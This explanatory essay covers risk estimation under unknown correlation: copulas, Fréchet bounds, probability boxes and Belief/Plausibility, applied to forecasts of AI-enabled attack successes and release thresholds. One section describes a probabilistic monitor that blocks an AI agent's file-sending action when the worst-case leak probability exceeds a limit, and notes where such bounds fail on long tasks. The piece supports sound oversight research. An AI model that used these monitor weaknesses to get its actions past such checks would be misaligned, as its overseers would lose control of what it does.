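Passing a few tests is weak evidence that a procedure's ranges are honest. If a procedure's ranges contain the true value 77% of the time, as when correlation was neglected, they will still contain at least nine of ten true values in 29% of ten-case tests. An honest 90% procedure does so in 74% of them. Telling the two apart reliably takes about 40 independent cases. Ten models from the same year don't count as ten independent cases if they share an evaluator and a test suite.

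A pass also applies only to the kind of quantity tested. METR's ranges describe performance on software tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by sight, a difference much larger than a factor of two in either direction. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from internal data published by OpenAI and Google that horizons on real work are much shorter than the benchmark implies and have grown more slowly. If he is right, METR's ranges could have perfect coverage for benchmark tasks and still mislead someone who used them to estimate what a model can do for an attacker.

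Testing each factor separately cannot reveal a neglected correlation between them. In the three-factor example with correlations of 0.5, the ranges for C, E and D each cover 90%, but the range for their product, calculated as if the factors were independent, covers only 77%.

To test the correlation, the analyst has to check the factors on the same models and record where each factor's true value fell in its predicted distribution, for example at the 80th percentile for C and the 70th for D. If the percentiles tend to be high together or low together across models, the errors are correlated. With 30 independent models and a true correlation of 0.5, the estimated correlation would usually lie between about 0.2 and 0.7, and would usually be high enough to reject independence. With six models, the estimate could easily be zero or below.

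## What can be said when the correlation is unknown

Six evaluated models are too few to measure a correlation, and an unreleased model may have no measurements. Assuming independence would only set the correlation to zero. An analyst has three other options. The most demanding is to identify what links the factors and simulate it. A less demanding one is to choose a copula, the function that joins separate distributions into a joint one, and try several strengths of correlation. The analyst can also assume nothing about the correlation and calculate dependence bounds, the lowest and highest results that the factors' distributions allow.

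### Simulating the common cause

In the three-factor example, R = C × E × D, a weak evaluation that failed to bring out the model's full ability could link the factors. C comes directly from the evaluation, E from the evaluators' comparison of prompts and tools, and D from a forecast of how many people will want a model that good. As before, suppose there is a 30% chance that the evaluation was weak, in which case each factor's true value is twice its estimate.

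Each run of the simulation first draws at random whether the evaluation was weak. If it was, the run doubles the medians of C, E and D. It then draws each factor's own error independently, with the usual standard deviations of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4 log10 units.

The analyst never enters a correlation, but one appears in the results. Among the runs with a sound evaluation, a high C reveals nothing about E, and the same is true among the runs with a weak one. When all the runs are pooled, however, a high C is more likely to come from a weak evaluation, and E and D are usually high in those runs too. Doubling a factor adds 0.30 to its logarithm, and a yes-or-no variable with a 30% chance of "yes" has a variance of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The shared variable therefore adds 0.30² × 0.21 = 0.019 to the variance of each log factor and to the covariance of each pair. For C and E,

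correlation = 0.019 / √[(0.09 + 0.019) × (0.04 + 0.019)] = 0.24

The correlation is 0.14 for C and D and 0.19 for E and D.

The chance of more than 3,000 successes a year rises from 3% to 15%. Most of that increase comes from the factors now being higher on average. If each factor had an independent 30% chance of being too low, the figure would be 11%, so the correlation accounts for the remaining four percentage points.

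This method requires four extra judgements, one about the probability of a weak evaluation and three about its effect on the factors. They are guesses, and the result is sensitive to them. The chance of more than 3,000 successes is 7% if the chance of a weak evaluation is 10%, and 23% if it is 50%. Later evidence can improve these guesses much more easily than it can improve a bare correlation coefficient. For example, if a second team that would notice a weak evaluation four times out of five finds nothing wrong, the probability of a weak evaluation falls from 30% to 8%, and the chance of more than 3,000 successes falls to 6%.

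When there are several causes, an analyst can draw a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from each condition to whatever it makes more or less likely. Touzet and colleagues give the example of a cyberattack whose chance of success depends jointly on the AI model's capabilities, the attacker's resources and the target's weaknesses. They value these networks because outsiders can inspect the assumptions, but warn that the arrows are a strong assumption and hard to validate. For processes with a fixed order of stages, Perrier proposes Markov chains, in which the probabilities at each stage depend on the outcome of the previous stage. All these models include only the links that someone thought of, and the simulation still independently draws any error that remains.

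### Varying the strength of a copula

An analyst can use a copula without explaining why the factors move together. The analyst keeps the ranges for C, E and D fixed, runs the simulation at several correlations and reports all the results. It is often more useful to start from a decision and find the correlation at which it would change.

Suppose a company will release the model only if the chance of more than 3,000 successes a year is below 5%. Under independence it is 3%, so the model passes. Since 3,000 is one log10 unit above the median of 300, the chance reaches 5% when 1.645 standard deviations equal one unit. That means a standard deviation of 0.61 and a variance of 0.37. Independence gives a variance of 0.29, and a correlation of ρ between every pair adds 0.52ρ. Hence

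ρ = (0.37 − 0.29) / 0.52 = 0.15

The company only needs to know whether the correlation is above 0.15. With a limit of 10%, the decision would change at a correlation of about 0.6. With a limit of 15%, it would never change, because even perfect correlation gives only 13%.

This requires little more than a few extra simulations, but it covers only a small part of the possibilities. Using a single correlation for all pairs leaves out cases in which some pairs are positively correlated and others negatively. The calculation also assumes a normal copula, under which joint extremes are relatively rare.

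A disaster can affect everything at once even when the correlation is low. *Upper Comonotonicity and Risk Aggregation under Dependence Uncertainty* (2024) gives an example with 1,000 borrowers, each with a 1% chance of default and a correlation below 0.1 with the others. The worst possible loss at the once-in-a-thousand-years level is 50 times what one would calculate if no such disaster had yet occurred. This can happen if all 1,000 borrowers default together once in a thousand years and otherwise default independently. In ordinary years, the lender would almost never see more than about 20 defaults and would have no evidence that all 1,000 could default together.

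### Bounds for events

Let two steps of an attack, A and B, each succeed with probability 0.1. Both can't succeed more often than A does, so the probability that both succeed is at most 0.1. It reaches 0.1 if B succeeds exactly when A does. At the other extreme, the two probabilities add up to only 0.2, so there is room for A and B never to succeed together, and the lowest possible value is 0. In general,

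max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B))

The chance that at least one step succeeds is 0.2 minus the chance that both do, so it lies between 0.1 and 0.2. These limits are implicit in the work of the logician George Boole, and the mathematician Maurice Fréchet derived them explicitly in 1935.

Not knowing the correlation matters far more when harm requires both events than when either is enough. If each event has a probability of 1 in 1,000, the chance of at least one is between 1 and 2 in 1,000, which is precise enough for most purposes. The chance of both could be anything from zero to 1 in 1,000, and the upper limit is a thousand times the figure under independence. The same uncertainty applies when a developer relies on two safeguards that each miss one dangerous request in a thousand, since a request gets through only if both miss it.

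The gap grows with the number of steps. If five steps each have a probability of 0.5, the probability that all of them occur is 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03 under independence, but the bounds are 0 and 0.5. If each step has a probability of 0.9, the probability is 0.59 under independence, with a lower bound of 5 × 0.9 − 4 = 0.5 and an upper bound of 0.9. The bounds are tightest when every step is nearly certain, but the steps that worry analysts rarely are.

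Partial knowledge of how the steps are related can narrow the bounds. Take the five steps with a probability of 0.5 each. If success at earlier steps never makes a later one less likely, the lower bound on the probability that all five succeed rises from 0 to about 0.03. If the analyst knows that two of the steps are independent, those two succeed together only a quarter of the time, so the upper bound falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Bounds are unnecessary if each step's probability is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding, because those probabilities already include the dependence.

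### Bounds for the three-factor example

The standard deviation of log R can be as high as 0.9, if the factors are perfectly correlated, and as low as zero, if their errors cancel completely. *Extremal Dependence Concepts* (Puccetti and Wang, 2015) shows that the errors in three normally distributed quantities can cancel completely if and only if the largest standard deviation is no greater than the sum of the other two. The standard deviations here, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4, meet this condition. If the standard deviation of log D were 0.6 instead of 0.4, they would not, and the standard deviation of log R would be at least 0.1.

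The correlations that achieve this are 0.25 between C and E, −0.88 between C and D, and −0.69 between E and D. An underestimate of D then exactly cancels any overestimate of C × E, so R is 300 with no uncertainty. This could happen if the analyst knew the total number of successes and guessed only how to divide it among the factors, but such an analyst would not need to multiply factors. So the 90% range for R could in principle be as narrow as the single point 300 or as wide as 10 to 9,100, the range under perfect correlation.

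The 95th percentile can be higher than the 9,100 found under perfect positive correlation, even though perfect positive correlation gives the highest variance and the highest mean. The 95th percentile is the smallest result among the top 5%. Perfect correlation pairs the highest C with the highest D, which produces a few enormous results and leaves the smallest result in that group fairly low. Within the top 5%, pairing the highest values of C with the lowest values of D, and vice versa, evens out the results and raises the smallest one. With E fixed at 3, the 95th percentile of R is 4,300 under perfect correlation between C and D, and 7,000 under this other pairing. When all three factors are uncertain, the 95th percentile can't exceed about 22,000, the typical result (on the log scale) in the top 5% under perfect correlation. *Value-at-Risk, Tail Value-at-Risk and upper tail transform of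 the sum of two* (2025) makes the same point about financial losses, that analysts need separate bounds for percentiles because perfect positive and perfect negative dependence don't always give the worst and best cases.

The table compares the options for the three-factor example.

| Assumption about dependence | Mean of R | Chance of more than 3,000 successes |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | 650 | 3% |
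| 30% chance of a weak evaluation | 2,000 | 15% |
| Normal copula, one correlation between 0 and 1 for all pairs | 650 to 2,600 | 3% to 13% |
| None | 300 to 2,600 | 0% to at most 32% |

The 15% for a weak evaluation lies outside the copula's range because a weak evaluation also raises the factors themselves.

### When the distributions are uncertain too

The methods so far assume that the analyst knows the distribution of every factor, which is seldom true. *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (Iskandar, 2026) drops this assumption as well by using probability boxes. A probability box is a pair of curves that encloses every cumulative distribution compatible with the evidence. For instance, if an analyst knows only the minimum, median and maximum of a quantity, half of the probability can lie anywhere between the minimum and the median, and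 the other half anywhere between the median and the maximum.

Iskandar's example, adapted from earlier work by Troffaes and Gosling, concerns the inspection of imported animals. An inspector tests ten animals from a herd. If diseased animals pass undetected, an outbreak follows, and if a test finds one, the owner loses the herd. The chance that an animal is infected lies between 0.0002 and 0.0032, with a median of 0.0016. An outbreak costs between 5 and 20 million, with a mean of 10 million. Both have probability boxes. The test's sensitivity (the share of diseased animals it detects) and specificity (the share of healthy animals it clears) have ordinary distributions, with means of 0.85 and 0.90.

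To calculate bounds, Iskandar cuts each of the four quantities into 20 equally likely slices, which gives 160,000 combinations, and finds the lowest and highest loss within each combination. What remains unknown is how much probability each combination should receive. One can think of a table with known row and column totals and blank cells. A linear programme, a standard method for maximising or minimising a weighted sum under fixed constraints, fills in the cells so that the probability of a loss below some level is as low as the totals permit, and then as high as they permit. Repeating this for many levels gives a probability box for the loss. (The bounds for two attack steps are the smallest case, a two-by-two table with totals of 0.1 and 0.9.)

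Iskandar ran eleven scenarios. In the table, "unknown" means that the calculation allowed any dependence.

| Scenario | Infection rate and outbreak cost | Sensitivity and specificity | Between the two pairs | Highest median loss (millions) | Highest chance of a loss above 3 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Independent | Independent | Independent | 2.912 | 47.7% |
| 2 | Normal copula | Independent | Independent | 2.856 | 46.4% |
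| 3 | Unknown | Independent | Independent | 3.024 | 50.2% |
| 4 | Independent | Normal copula | Independent | 2.912 | 47.5% |
| 5 | Independent | Unknown | Independent | 2.940 | 47.5% |
| 6 | Normal copula | Normal copula | Independent | 2.884 | 46.3% |
| 7 | Normal copula | Unknown | Independent | 2.884 | 46.2% |
| 8 | Unknown | Normal copula | Independent | 3.024 | 50.0% |
| 9 | Unknown | Unknown | Independent | 2.968 | 50.0% |
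| 10 | Independent | Normal copula | Unknown | 3.080 | 52.5% |
| 11 | Normal copula | Normal copula | Normal copula | 2.912 | 47.7% |

In every scenario, the lower limit was 0.308 million for the median loss and zero for the probability of a loss above 3 million. Iskandar concludes that dependence mainly affects the pessimistic side and that independence should be assumed deliberately, never by default.

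The direction of this result is convincing, but the effect is small. Leaving the dependence between the two pairs unknown (scenario 10 compared with scenario 4) raises the upper limit on the chance of a large loss by five percentage points. The interval already ran from 0% to 47.5%, so nearly all of its width comes from not knowing the distributions of infection rate and outbreak cost. Some of the differences also look like numerical error. Scenario 9 permits everything scenario 3 does and more, so its upper limits should be at least as high, but they are lower. Leaving all the dependence unknown at once would widen the bounds further, but no scenario does this.

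The main drawback is the amount of computation required. Dividing 20 uncertain quantities into only five slices each gives about 95 trillion combinations. Iskandar suggests evaluating a sample of them or replacing a slow model with a fast approximation. He also warns that if the evidence behind the boxes is biased, cautious bounds will not correct the bias.

### Bounds on what an AI agent may do

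Bounds can also serve as a safety check. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* describes a monitor that calculates the highest possible probability that an agent's next action would break a rule, and blocks the action if this exceeds a limit. In one example, an agent redacts confidential details from a file, merges it with a second file and sends the merged file to an outside company. The first file is confidential with probability 0.9, the redaction tool fails with probability 0.1, and the second file is confidential with probability 0.2.

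Under independence, the chance of a leak is 27.2%. The worst case is 30%, which would require the tool to fail only on confidential material and only when the second file is harmless. One link is then positive and the other negative, so raising a single correlation for the whole system would not have found this worst case. The difference is small, but a monitor with a limit of 30% would block the action in one case and allow it in the other. (The lowest possible figure is 20%, the chance that the second file alone is confidential.)

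Assuming independence can also overstate the risk, as it did in the tests where the files were known to be positively correlated. Positive correlation lowers the probability that at least one file is confidential, just as it lowers the probability that at least one of several alternative routes leads to harm. Even knowing only the sign of the correlation can tighten the monitor's bound.

An exact calculation takes too long for a live system, because every additional yes-or-no fact doubles the number of possible situations. The monitor therefore tracks only the probability of each fact and the probability that both facts in each pair are true. The resulting bound may be too high but is never below the true worst case. Computing it took about a quarter of a second on average on the agent benchmarks.

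Long tasks are a more serious problem, because the bound can rise towards 100% even if each risk is small. If an agent merges 100 files that each have a 1% chance of being confidential, the upper bound on the chance of a leak is 100%, whereas the chance would be about 63% if the risks were independent. A monitor that relied on the bound would eventually block nearly everything.

### Belief and plausibility

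Some analysts prefer not to express ignorance as a probability. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that a single probability of catastrophe mixes randomness with ignorance, and that ignorance dominates in AI risk. He gives the example of a six-sided die of which someone has seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. One side certainly has a star, which gives a figure of 1/6 that Lohn calls Belief. Two sides are certainly blank, so up to four could have stars, which gives a Plausibility of 4/6. If asked for a probability, the person might say 1/3, the share of stars among the three sides seen.

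Lohn proposes that experts divide their judgement into certainty that the catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance, with the three adding up to one. He calculates the probability by dividing the certainty that it will happen by the sum of the first two. A stated probability of 25% could then mean 0.25 for, 0.75 against and no ignorance, or 0.001 for, 0.003 against and 0.996 ignorance, which are very different messages to a policymaker. He recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities but also ask how strong the evidence is that the risk will occur and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

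Dependence bounds fit this scheme well. For the five steps of 0.5, Belief in complete success is 0 and Plausibility is 0.5, and the gap between them is due entirely to the unknown correlation. (Lohn warns that one can't always read the two numbers as bounds on a probability, especially after combining experts who disagree.)

The scheme still requires thinking about correlation. If two experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe and ignorant about the rest, the standard rules give a combined Belief of 32%, which is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80. This assumes the experts are independent sources. For experts who have read the same articles, Lohn recommends a different rule that works more like an average. In one of his examples, Belief is about 8% if the experts are independent and 5% if they share their evidence. He also acknowledges that the rules can give paradoxical results and that experts have had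 less practice with Belief and Plausibility than with probabilities. His two questions are worth asking even without using the rules to combine the answers.

### Whether wide bounds are any use

The obvious objection to bounds is that they are often too wide to base a decision on. A company with a limit of 5% can't decide whether to release its model if the chance of more than 3,000 successes is somewhere between 0% and 32%. The usual reply is that the width reflects real uncertainty, which a narrower range would only hide.

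The reply is right about the danger of false precision, but the width of the bounds overstates what an informed analyst doesn't know. The bounds include every mathematically possible arrangement, even ones that no one believes in, such as errors in D that exactly cancel those in C and E. An analyst who is confident that the errors aren't negatively correlated, and who accepts a normal copula, can replace the interval of 0% to 32% with one of 3% to 13%. But each of these assumptions could be wrong. *Value-at-Risk, Tail Value-at-Risk and upper tail transform of the sum of two* notes that adding information on dependence tightens the bounds but also introduces a new risk of error. It seems best to publish both intervals, along with the arrangement that produces each end, so that readers can judge how plausible those arrangements are.

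Wide bounds can also settle a decision if the options are compared in the right way, and Iskandar lists several rules for doing so. Under interval dominance, an option is preferred only if its worst expected result is better than the other option's best expected result. Maximality involves comparing the options under each possible joint distribution in turn. A more cautious rule is to choose the option with the best worst case.

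Suppose each success does $1,000 of damage, so the expected damage is between $300,000 and $2.6 million a year, and a safeguard would block half of all attempts. With the safeguard, the expected damage is between $150,000 and $1.3 million. The two intervals overlap, so interval dominance cannot be used to choose between the options. But the safeguard saves at least $150,000 a year whatever the correlation is. If it costs $100,000 a year, it is worth buying, and research into the correlation would be wasted effort. If it costs $500,000, it pays for itself only if the expected number of successes is above 1,000. Under a normal copula, this requires a correlation of about 0.3 between every pair of factors, so it is worth finding out whether the correlation is that high.
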